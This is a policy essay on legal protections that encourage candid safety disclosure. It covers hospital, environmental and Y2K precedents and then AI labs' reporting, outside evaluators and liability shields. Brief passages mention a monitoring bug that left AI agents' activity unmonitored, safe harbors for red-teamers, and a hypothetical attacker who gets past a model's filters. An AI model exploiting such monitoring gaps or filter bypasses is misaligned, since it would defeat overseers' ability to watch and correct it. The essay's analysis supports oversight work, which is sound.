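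The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 creates a privilege for "patient safety work product", which is mostly analysis that a hospital prepares for a patient safety organization and sends to it. Neither plaintiffs nor licensing boards can demand this material or use it as evidence. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses it in a form that identifies someone faces a fine of up to $10,000. A hospital may not punish employees who report in good faith.

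The privilege doesn't cover original records. If a nurse gives a patient ten times the right dose because two drugs come in nearly identical vials, the family's lawyer can get the chart, which shows the dose, and question the nurse under oath, but can't get the hospital's analysis that found the vials were to blame. Sending the chart to the organization doesn't make it privileged. A judge can also release protected material for a criminal trial, after reading it in private, if it contains important evidence of a crime that isn't reasonably available elsewhere. The government's implementing rule, *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* (Federal Register, 2008), requires hospitals to keep meeting their other reporting duties, using documents from outside the protected system.

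*The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025), a review by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), concluded that after 20 years the program had helped some hospitals but had fallen short nationally. The share of hospitalised Medicare patients harmed by their care was 27% in 2008 and 25% in 2018. Hospitals' own systems missed about half of these incidents, so nobody could have reported them to an outside body.

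The act also provided for a national database to collect reports from all the organizations. In 2022, only 3 of the 44 organizations known to work with hospitals sent it any reports. The database received 200,110 reports that year, while a single organization told the HHS OIG that it collects 500,000.

Distrust of the privilege is part of the reason. Some hospitals doubt that it will keep their reports out of lawsuits and refuse to work with an organization. Others fear that the health department will punish them for what they send to the database. But the inspectors interviewed only four hospitals and five organizations. Another reason is incompatible data. In 2019 the HHS OIG found that 31 of 74 organizations couldn't contribute to the database because they didn't use its format.

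### Telling the patient

From 2001, the University of Michigan's hospitals investigated injuries and told patients what they found, which was close to the opposite of confidentiality. If the care had been unreasonable, they apologised and offered compensation. If it had been appropriate, they explained why and defended themselves in court.

In a 2010 study in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, Kachalia and colleagues compared claims before and after the change, using data from 1995 to 2007. New claims fell 36%, from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits fell 65%, from 2.13 to 0.75. The median time to resolve a claim fell from 1.36 years to 0.95, and liability costs fell by more than half.

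These effects are large, but they come from one hospital system with no comparison group. Kachalia and colleagues cautioned that claims may have been falling elsewhere in Michigan during the later years. The hospitals also changed several things at once, so the study can't separate the effect of candour from that of prompt payment.

State apology laws are a closer test of what legal protection does on its own. Most US states have laws that stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence, but many of these laws protect only expressions of sympathy. Under those laws, a patient can still quote "I'm sorry, I cut the wrong artery" as an admission of fault.

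McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi studied malpractice claims under apology laws in a 2019 *Stanford Law Review* article. For surgeons, they found no substantial effect on the chance of a claim or the average payment. Doctors who did not regularly perform surgery became more likely to face a lawsuit, and their average payment rose. One plausible reason is that an apology may be the first sign a patient gets that something went wrong. The law keeps the apology from the jury but doesn't stop the patient from acting on it. Earlier work by Ho and Liu was more favourable, finding smaller payments in cases of severe injury.

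Michigan's results are compatible with those of the apology laws, because the Michigan hospitals gave injured patients an explanation and often money, and an apology law provides neither.

### Environment

Under its audit policy, adopted in 1995 and revised in 2000, the EPA reduces fines for companies that report their own violations, but it doesn't keep their reports secret. The policy addresses the problem Coors faced when it investigated its own pollution.

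A fine for pollution usually has two parts. One recovers the money the company saved by breaking the law, and the other punishes it according to how serious the violation was. When a company reports its own violation, the EPA normally still collects the savings. It waives the punitive part if the company found the violation through a systematic audit and meets eight other conditions, and cuts it by 75% if the company meets the eight but found the violation some other way. If a factory saved $80,000 by not installing a filter and would ordinarily owe another $200,000 as punishment, it would pay $80,000 if it qualified for the full waiver, $130,000 if it qualified for the 75% cut, and $280,000 if inspectors caught it.

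To qualify under the EPA's policy, a company must report a violation in writing within 21 days of discovering it, usually fix the problem within 60 days, and take steps to prevent another. The policy excludes violations that the company found through monitoring the law already required, that the government or a plaintiff was about to find, that caused serious harm, or that repeat a recent violation at the same site. The EPA promises not to recommend criminal charges against a company that qualifies, but individual managers can still face them. People harmed by the pollution can still sue and demand the audit report.

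Researchers have studied lenient treatment for companies that disclose their own violations more thoroughly than most of the other designs. Short and Toffel found in 2008 that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently inspected them or taken action against them, so leniency seems to work best when companies also fear getting caught. In a 2011 study, they found that facilities that disclosed went on to comply better and pollute less, and that regulators shifted their attention to other facilities, which appears to have been justified.

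In a 2004 study, Pfaff and Sanchirico compared the violations companies disclosed to the EPA with those the agency found itself. The disclosed violations were typically minor, and more often concerned paperwork than emissions. Companies may have few serious violations to report, or they may report the minor ones and withhold the rest.

More than twenty states have gone further than the EPA, with laws that grant immunity or keep audit reports out of court. The EPA has opposed such laws. Guerrero and Innes found that broad immunity raised toxic emissions, which supports the EPA's position.

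### Software and the year 2000

The closest precedent for protecting an AI lab's published warning is a law about the Year 2000 computer problem. A lot of older software stored years as two digits, so it might read 2000 as 1900 or fail. Companies could have helped one another by sharing their test results. But several industries told Congress that they were holding back because they feared lawsuits if their statements proved wrong, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating The Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*.

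In October 1998, President Clinton signed the *Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act* (U.S. Congress, 1998), which protected companies' statements. Burton's *Year 2000 Readiness Disclosure Act* quotes him as wanting to protect businesses that shared information "with the public or with each other".

First, if a company labeled a written statement a "year 2000 readiness disclosure", private plaintiffs could not use it against the company to prove that what it said was true. If a firm had written in such a disclosure that its payroll program would fail on January 1, 2000, a customer whose staff went unpaid could not offer that sentence as proof of the defect, though the usual rule on party admissions would have allowed it. The customer would have to prove the defect some other way, such as by having an expert test the program. As worded, though, the act still let the customer use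 the sentence to show that the firm had known of a problem.

Second, the act made it harder to sue over a statement that turned out to be false. The plaintiff had to show by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than usual, that the statement was material and that the company knew it was false, meant to mislead, or recklessly disregarded its accuracy.

Congress attached many exceptions to the protection. Regulators could use the statements freely when enforcing the law. Investors could still sue over statements in a company's securities filings, and consumers could sue over claims in its advertisements. A customer could cite a disclosure as a sign that the company was about to break its contract. Judges could withdraw the protection from a company that used it in bad faith, and anyone could still ask a court for an injunction. The protection covered only statements made by July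 14, 2001.

Companies got much stronger protection for answering certain government surveys. An agency that designated a survey under the act could not share the answers without the company's consent, and nobody could use them in any civil suit. The act also suspended antitrust law for companies that worked together on fixes or shared information about them, as long as they didn't agree on prices or output, divide up a market or organise a boycott.

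It is unclear how much difference any of this made. In February 1999, four months after the act passed, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem still complained that companies disclosed very little. The companies most often cited fear of litigation and loss of competitive advantage, and the act could help only with the first. In early 1999 the GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the White House's year 2000 council lacked readiness data on railways, health care and local police. The GAO suggested considering a legal requirement to disclose the data if voluntary surveys didn't produce it. The council's later reports filled several of the gaps.

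The best evidence in the act's favour comes from the council's chairman. In *Y2K Council Chairman Koskinen on Year-end Preparations*, Koskinen (1999) testified that confidentiality had made candid answers to the surveys substantially more likely. He noted that some companies had admitted to being behind their peers, which companies trying only to look good would be unlikely to do. However, he had lobbied for the act, and he was talking about the confidential surveys, so his testimony is weak evidence about the protection for public statements.

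Companies had other reasons to speak. Securities regulators required public companies to disclose their readiness and took action against brokers who failed to report theirs. Banks wanted to know whether the telephone network would work, and telephone companies wanted to know about the power grid. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the final report of the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, credited information sharing, among other things, with the smooth transition but didn't try to measure the act's effect. It also noted that companies had no incentive to report the failures that did occur. The act reduced the risk of speaking but gave companies no reason to do so, and customers and regulators presumably stopped asking once the deadline had passed.

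### Rule 407 and self-criticism

Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence applies in every industry. If a shop installs a handrail the day after a customer falls down its stairs, the customer can't use the new handrail to prove that the shop was negligent. Since 1997 the rule has also stopped plaintiffs from using a later design change or warning to prove that a product was defective. The rules committee's main reason for the rule was to avoid discouraging people from making things safer.

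The rule is narrow. A plaintiff can still mention the handrail for another purpose, such as showing that the shop could have fitted one if the shop denies it. The rule doesn't cover changes made before the injury. Most federal appeals courts that have considered the question hold that it covers the repair but not the investigation that led to it, so a jury can see a company's report on why its product failed.

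Nobody seems to have shown that Rule 407 leads to more repairs. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), California's highest court doubted that such a rule would, and refused to apply the state's version to strict product liability. The court reasoned that a manufacturer that sells thousands of units will fix a defect anyway to avoid many more lawsuits.

Some courts have tried to protect the investigation as well. In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a patient's estate asked for the minutes of staff meetings where doctors had reviewed the death. A federal judge in Washington refused, reasoning that doctors would not criticise one another frankly if their words might appear in a malpractice suit. Other courts extended the idea to companies' internal reviews, and lawyers came to call it the self-critical analysis privilege.

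Many federal courts now decline to recognise the self-critical analysis privilege, which would let a company withhold candid internal reviews from people suing it. A company therefore can't safely rely on the privilege when deciding what to write down. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), an injured crew member asked for the minutes of his ship's safety committee, and the federal appeals court for the western states ordered the company to hand them over. The court did not decide whether the privilege exists, but held that even if it does, it does not cover routine safety reviews from before an accident. The court reasoned that companies hold such reviews to prevent accidents and avoid being sued, and would go on holding them without a privilege. It added that a company could claim the privilege only for a document that it had written expecting confidentiality and had kept confidential.

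### Why the law rarely protects public statements

Only the Year 2000 act was meant to protect what a company tells the public about dangers in its own product. Rule 407 can cover a warning that a company issues after someone is hurt, but not one it issued beforehand. NASA and the patient safety organizations keep reports confidential. Under *Dowling*, a company that publishes its self-criticism gives up any claim to the privilege.

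Confidentiality is easier to defend than protection for public statements, because without it nobody outside the organization would have seen the report. Protecting a public statement means that jurors can't consider something anyone can read online. Public statements also tend to serve several purposes at once, such as warning customers, reassuring investors and advertising how careful the company is, and lawmakers don't want to shield the advertising. Congress dealt with this in 1998 through labels, exceptions and an end date.

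Because these reports are confidential, the public learns little from them. A pilot's report can lead the FAA to fix a confusing landing approach, and passengers benefit without ever reading it. Confidentiality works when someone other than the public can remove the danger, but it works badly when people have to protect themselves.

### What victims lose

The usual objection to all these protections is that they hide wrongdoing from the people it hurt. How much they hide depends largely on what the organization would have written without them. A hospital might write 100 frank reviews a year with a privilege and 40 without one. The privilege then denies injured patients 40 reviews they could otherwise have used, but it also produces 60 more, which may prevent later injuries. If the hospital would have written 95 anyway, the privilege adds only five reviews and mostly hides evidence.

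The better designs therefore withhold protection from material that people would produce anyway. Hospitals keep medical records whether or not anyone studies their errors, so patients can still get those records. The EPA does not reduce penalties for violations found through monitoring that the law requires. Companies would have filed securities reports and advertised their software in 1999 even without a special law, so the law did not protect those statements. The judges in *Dowling* applied the same reasoning to routine safety meetings.

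It is hard to limit this protection to candid safety reports, because organizations can try to extend it to ordinary records. Patient advocates told the HHS Office of Inspector General that hospitals may report an event to a patient safety organization just to keep it from the family. HealthExec reported that HHS issued guidance in 2016 against a similar practice, in which providers stored records they were legally required to keep inside the protected system and then called them confidential.

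Courts disagree about which documents the federal privilege covers. In *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), a malpractice case, Kentucky's highest court held that it does not cover incident reports that state law requires hospitals to make. A federal appeals court read the privilege more broadly in *In re Baycare Medical Group Inc* (2024). A doctor had sued her former employers for discrimination, and the trial judge had ordered them to produce quality files and referral logs. The appeals court sided with the employers, ruling that a document can be privileged even if improving patient safety was not its only purpose. The employers could therefore withhold evidence in a discrimination case under a privilege that Congress created so that hospitals could learn from injuries to patients.

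## Protections for candid disclosure by AI developers

In 1998, Congress limited the use of companies' statements about the year 2000 problem as evidence against them in civil lawsuits. No American law does the same for AI labs' warnings. Labs get some confidentiality when they report to a state, and Anthropic has let outside evaluators into its offices on agreed terms. All other protections are only proposals, and few would stop anyone from using a lab's own words against it.

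People also use "safe harbor" for two different protections. One protects a developer from lawsuits or penalties if it meets certain conditions. The other protects outside researchers from the developer, which might otherwise sue them or close their accounts for probing its model.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Whom it protects | What it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential reports under SB 53 | In force since January | Labs | Reporting to government |
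| Anthropic's arrangement with METR | Running since October | Evaluators' freedom to publish; some of Anthropic's secrets | Testing and publishing |
| Safe harbors for evaluators | Proposed | Outside researchers and auditors | Testing |
| RISE Act (federal) | Introduced in June 2025; seems to have gone no further | Developers, when licensed professionals use their AI | Publishing |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Does not appear to have become law | Developers of the largest models | Publishing |
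| Tiered disclosure | Proposed | Labs | Reporting to government and publishing |
| An evidence rule like the Year 2000 act's | No bill seems to exist | Labs | Publishing |
| Antitrust waiver | Requested; not granted | Labs that cooperate | Sharing findings with rivals |

### Confidential reports to the state

Under SB 53, California's public records law does not cover reports of critical safety incidents, summaries of the risks from internal use, or reports from whistleblowers, so a journalist or a competitor can't get them by asking the state. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives the labs' reports, will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. The EU's AI Act similarly requires officials to protect the trade secrets that developers give them.

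California's exemption from public disclosure protects a lab from bad publicity but offers little other protection. It is not a legal privilege, so someone suing the lab can still demand the lab's own copy of a report. The Office of Emergency Services may also share reports with other state agencies and the federal government, as long as it considers the risks to trade secrets and security. A lab's report could therefore reach officials who might restrict its model. State officials also know which lab sent each report, whereas NASA removes pilots' names from the reports they submit.

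The act also lets labs redact parts of the documents they must publish, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. It does not list fear of a lawsuit as a reason. A lab that redacts a document must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the listed concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

### Evaluators inside the company

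Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had started giving a METR team access much like an employee's. The company said it wanted the public to be able to hold it accountable, but couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), METR may publish its findings and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions within categories set in advance, but it decides what falls within them.

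Amodei proposed in September that the company could remove information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) recount in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that the company could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

METR has shown that it will publish unwelcome findings. In May, before the new arrangement, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion. One reason was that a staff survey was too small and loosely worded to show much.

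A second review, in November, exposed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. In its August risk report, the company said that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A doubling matters because it is part of Anthropic's capability threshold for automated research. METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and that the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but judged that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

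The public sentence was true, since Anthropic's best estimate was below two, but it left out the doubt about that estimate, which was the most important part. Outsiders can't normally detect this kind of softened wording. METR did because it could compare the two documents.

The main weakness of these protections is that Anthropic can redact what evaluators publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion report published the same day, disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The work began in August, before the October announcement, under terms that let Anthropic redact anything that wasn't already public. METR could tell readers that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. The newer terms are narrower as written, but Anthropic defended the earlier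 redactions as protecting information that could speed up other developers, and it could give the same reason for redacting "commercially sensitive" material.

The chair of a House of Commons committee then asked Anthropic about the redactions. Chris White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that Anthropic could not give the committee the full report or the missing information, and accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026). So the arrangement gives METR more information but does not necessarily give a government any more.

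It also gives Anthropic no immunity, although a report by METR may be slightly harder to use in court than a system card. Because METR controls its own conclusions, a judge probably wouldn't treat them as Anthropic's statements, and the hearsay rule might then prevent plaintiffs from using the report to prove that its contents are true. Plaintiffs could still call the evaluators as witnesses and demand the records they saw. Anthropic may already have given up part of this advantage, because the party-admission rule also covers statements that a litigant has adopted as its own, and White told the committee that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions.

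### How much an evaluator should publish

Charnock and colleagues set out four options for publishing the results of such an assessment: nothing, a bare statement that it took place, a summary, or a detailed report with the evidence. The less the evaluator publishes, the smaller the lab's disclosure penalty and the more willing the lab will be to let evaluators in. But a bare statement could be worse than publishing nothing, because people might take the assessment as a sign that there were no problems.

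They also describe an exit clause, which would let a developer block the findings as long as the evaluator could still disclose the purpose and dates of the visit. This would make it easier to recruit nervous labs, but readers couldn't tell whether a lab had blocked the findings to hide a terrible result or to protect trade secrets.

Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every three months, with only limited redactions allowed and a note wherever a redaction affects the conclusions. The developer would have to publish its response. They suggest reporting serious problems first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board, and in exceptional cases to a government body. They acknowledge that labs may be less willing to take part if evaluators can go to the government.

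Under tiered disclosure, a lab gives different readers different versions of its reports. Jackson and colleagues call for this in general terms. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full audit report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. This suits information that would help attackers, such as the steps of a working exploit. It reduces legal risk much less, because a court can order the lab to produce the full version, and regulators, who can do the most damage to the lab, may already have it.

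### Safe harbors for the people who test

Outside researchers face a different risk than labs do. Their tests can look like misuse, so a company might suspend their accounts or sue them. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) asked companies to promise not to suspend or sue people who test in good faith and follow established practice for reporting security flaws. It also argued that the company alone should not decide what counts as good faith. Meta's and Anthropic's policies at the time left that decision to the company.

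Brundage and colleagues would extend this protection to auditors, who typically have far less money than the labs they audit. An auditor might turn down the riskiest models for fear that a lab would sue over a critical report that hurt its share price. Brundage and colleagues propose that lawmakers and developers protect auditors who follow established best practices, but they warn against a gap in which neither the auditor nor the developer is liable for harm the audit was supposed to prevent. Developers could offer much of this protection by contract without waiting for a law. Bommasani and colleagues also recommended that California's lawmakers adopt safe harbors for evaluators.

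These proposals make testing easier for everyone except the lab. If anything, they would raise the lab's disclosure penalty, because more people would find its mistakes and feel free to publish them. The benefit is that a lab that tests poorly would be more likely to get caught.

### Shields for developers

Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. It would protect a developer from civil suits over errors its AI makes while a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, is using it to serve a client. To qualify, the developer would have to publish a model card, the specification that guides the model's behaviour, and documentation of the model's known failures, and update them within 30 days of discovering a new failure. The protection would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct. The bill will lapse when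 the current session ends in early January unless Congress acts on it.

The RISE Act would reward developers for disclosing failures instead of penalizing them, because a developer that admitted a failure would be better protected from liability than one that hid it. But developers would have to publish only the failures they know about, so one that never looked for failures would have little to publish and could still qualify for protection.

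The Illinois bill SB 3444 would shield the developer of a very large model from liability for "critical harms", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The shield would apply only if the developer had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published its safety and transparency reports. OpenAI supported the bill in the spring of 2026, and Anthropic opposed it. In 2026 Illinois instead passed SB 315, which requires audits.

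Under SB 3444, a merely careless lab would owe nothing after a catastrophe. That removes most of the liability that gives labs a reason to test their models. Brundage and colleagues take no position on liability shields in general, but they think the case for them is strongest when a user deliberately misuses a model in a way that even the best precautions could not plausibly have prevented. They warn that a broad shield in exchange for a shallow audit would be worse for almost everyone.

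### Protecting the warning, or the conversation

A rule modelled on the Year 2000 act of 1998 would protect much less. In its weakest form, it would prevent a good-faith published warning from proving fault on its own. This would change little, because a phrase like "we cannot rule out" rarely proves fault alone anyway. A stronger version would follow the act and stop private plaintiffs from using the warning to prove that what it says is true, though they could still use it to prove what the lab knew.

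The antitrust waiver that Amodei requested in September would protect conversations between labs. Under current law, a lab can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a planned collaboration, but a favourable answer doesn't prevent private suits like the one ChatGPT and Claude subscribers filed that month. Only Congress can prevent such suits. A 2015 law similarly protects companies from antitrust claims when they exchange information about cyber threats, although Congress made the law temporary and has had to keep renewing it. A waiver for comparing test results would be easy to defend on the same grounds, but one for agreeing when to release products would be much harder to defend because a cartel would want to make the same kind of agreement.

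### The rules applied to one case

Suppose that in June a lab tests a new model and finds that it can break into a common type of hospital server in 8 out of 10 attempts, with no human help after the first instruction. The lab tells the server's maker, adds filters, describes the finding in the system card and releases the model in September. In November a criminal gets past the filters and uses the model to shut down a group of hospitals for a week. The hospitals lose $40 million and a patient dies. The hospitals and the patient's family sue the lab for negligence.

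| Rule | What it would protect | What the victims could still prove | How a dishonest lab might exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential reports to the state | The state's copy, from the press and public | Everything, using the lab's own records | Send one vague paragraph, then cite it as proof of openness |
| Evaluators with limited redactions | Details the lab removes from the public report | Everything; a judge can order the full version | Call damaging evidence commercially sensitive |
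| Tiered disclosure | The full report, from the public | Everything, using the full report | Put the finding only in the tier nobody else reads |
| RISE Act | Nothing here, because no licensed professional was serving a client | Everything | Avoid looking for failures it would have to publish |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Nothing, because the harm is too small | Everything | Publish a thin report and count on the shield if disaster strikes |
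| Year 2000-style rule | The system card, as proof that the model could break in | The same ability from test logs or a repeat test; the lab's knowledge from the card | Label ordinary records or advertising as warnings |
| Antitrust waiver | Talks with other labs about the finding | Everything | Use safety talks to delay a rival's product |

The Illinois bill gives the strangest result, because the lab could owe less if the attack did more damage. The bill covers crimes that a model commits without meaningful human involvement, and this attack might well be one. If the attack spread to more hospitals and did $900 million of property damage, the victims could sue for negligence as usual, but at $1.1 billion they would have to prove recklessness. That would be very hard, because the lab in this example told the server's maker and added filters.

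A safe harbor for researchers might have prevented the attack, and it would take nothing from the victims. If an outside researcher had found the way around the filters in October and had not been afraid to report it, the lab could have fixed the flaw before the criminal used it.

The Year 2000-style rule is the only one that protects the lab's public warning from the victims' lawyers, but it makes little difference to this trial because the lawyers can use the logs of the 10 attempts to prove the same thing as the system card. An expert could also repeat the test if the lab had kept the model. The rule matters more for a lab deciding whether to publish a doubt than for one deciding whether to run a test, since a test creates logs that the rule doesn't protect.

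None of these rules would have prevented the export-control order against Anthropic in June. An AI version of the Year 2000 act would presumably let regulators use the warnings, as the original did, because nobody wants officials to ignore a warning about a cyberweapon. A better protection would be to require an agency to test comparable models by the same standard before it restricts one lab's model for its capabilities. The agency would also have to explain any difference in treatment, and there would be an exception for real emergencies. The government could still act on a lab's warning, but it would be harder to restrict only the lab that gave one.

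### Whether liability is what makes labs careful

Critics of liability shields argue that labs take precautions because they expect to pay if something goes wrong. A lab knows far more about its models than any regulator does, so making it pay for harm gives it a reason to guard against risks that a regulator's checklist might miss.

Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a court held that a tugboat should have carried a working radio receiver, although tugboats commonly went without one. The court compared the cost of a radio with the value of the cargo lost without it. A safe harbor for companies that followed normal industry practice would have protected the tugboat's owner. AI labs largely write their own practices, so the danger of setting the standard too low is greater for them.

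Kierans and colleagues also argue that careful labs already benefit from documenting their work, because good records reduce their exposure to liability. They use the example of nuclear power, where an operator remains responsible for harm caused by outsiders if its security was inadequate. But US law caps the nuclear industry's liability for an accident, under a scheme that ensures victims get some compensation quickly. Kierans and colleagues think a cap could help persuade AI labs to adopt strict safety standards, but point out that it would not reduce the damage from an accident.

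The best reply is that a law can protect the report and still let victims sue over the harm. If the hospital case went to trial under a Year 2000-style rule, the lab would still have to pay damages for inadequate filters, but the victims would have to prove the filters were inadequate using evidence other than the lab's own disclosures. They could still quote the system card in their complaint, since the rule governs only what counts as proof at trial.

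That reply is convincing only if the protection leads to reports that would not otherwise exist. SB 53 already requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, and protecting those would mostly take evidence away from victims. The case for protection is stronger for disclosures no law requires, such as OpenAI's announcement in August that it could not yet rule out that Astra was Critical. A sensible rule would cover voluntary warnings like that one, exclude the underlying test records and any advertising, and lapse after a few years unless lawmakers renewed it. The lab should also lose the protection if it quotes the warning in its own defence, since otherwise it could use the warning to show the jury its honesty while preventing victims from using it as evidence.

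### Removing the choice to stay ignorant

Even a well-designed evidence rule would do little to encourage disclosure by a lab that prefers not to know its models' risks. Mandatory testing addresses this problem because a lab can't claim ignorance of a result it had to obtain. In the earlier numerical example, even a small penalty for not testing was enough to make the lab test and disclose.

SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, which they can revise. Judging by the text that Charnock and colleagues quote, the audits that Illinois will require need only check compliance with the law's section on frameworks, so an auditor could confirm that a lab ran every test it had promised without assessing whether those tests were any good. The EU's code of practice comes closer to checking the quality of tests, since companies that sign it agree to have qualified outside evaluators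 test their models.

Outside evaluation makes it harder to pass off a perfunctory test as a real one, because someone else can see how many attempts the model got and what tools it had. In a three-week pilot at Anthropic in March, one METR employee found several previously unknown weaknesses in the company's monitoring of its own AI agents. One was a bug that left some of the agents' activity unmonitored, which Anthropic fixed in less than a day.

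Outside reviewers who get access to a developer don't always test its models. Brinsa reports that METR used records and interviews for the November assessment, and neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. It could judge what Anthropic had measured, but couldn't run experiments to check whether Anthropic had elicited everything the models could do. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI, they couldn't query the model involved either. They had planned to spend two days there but needed six.

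Another weakness of voluntary visits, Charnock and colleagues point out, is that a lab may commission one when it expects a good result. Other industries don't leave this choice to the company. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two inspectors at every plant, the largest American banks have government examiners permanently on site, and a slaughterhouse can't operate without a federal inspector present. Charnock and colleagues want AI labs to have evaluators on site continuously too, but they doubt enough qualified people are available yet.

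A legal duty to admit evaluators would also solve some of the problems of having to persuade labs to admit them. An exit clause would be unnecessary, and a lab couldn't refuse to take part on the grounds that evaluators might report a serious danger to the government. The evaluators would still need their own safe harbor, and someone other than the lab would have to settle disputes over redactions. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by December 15 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.
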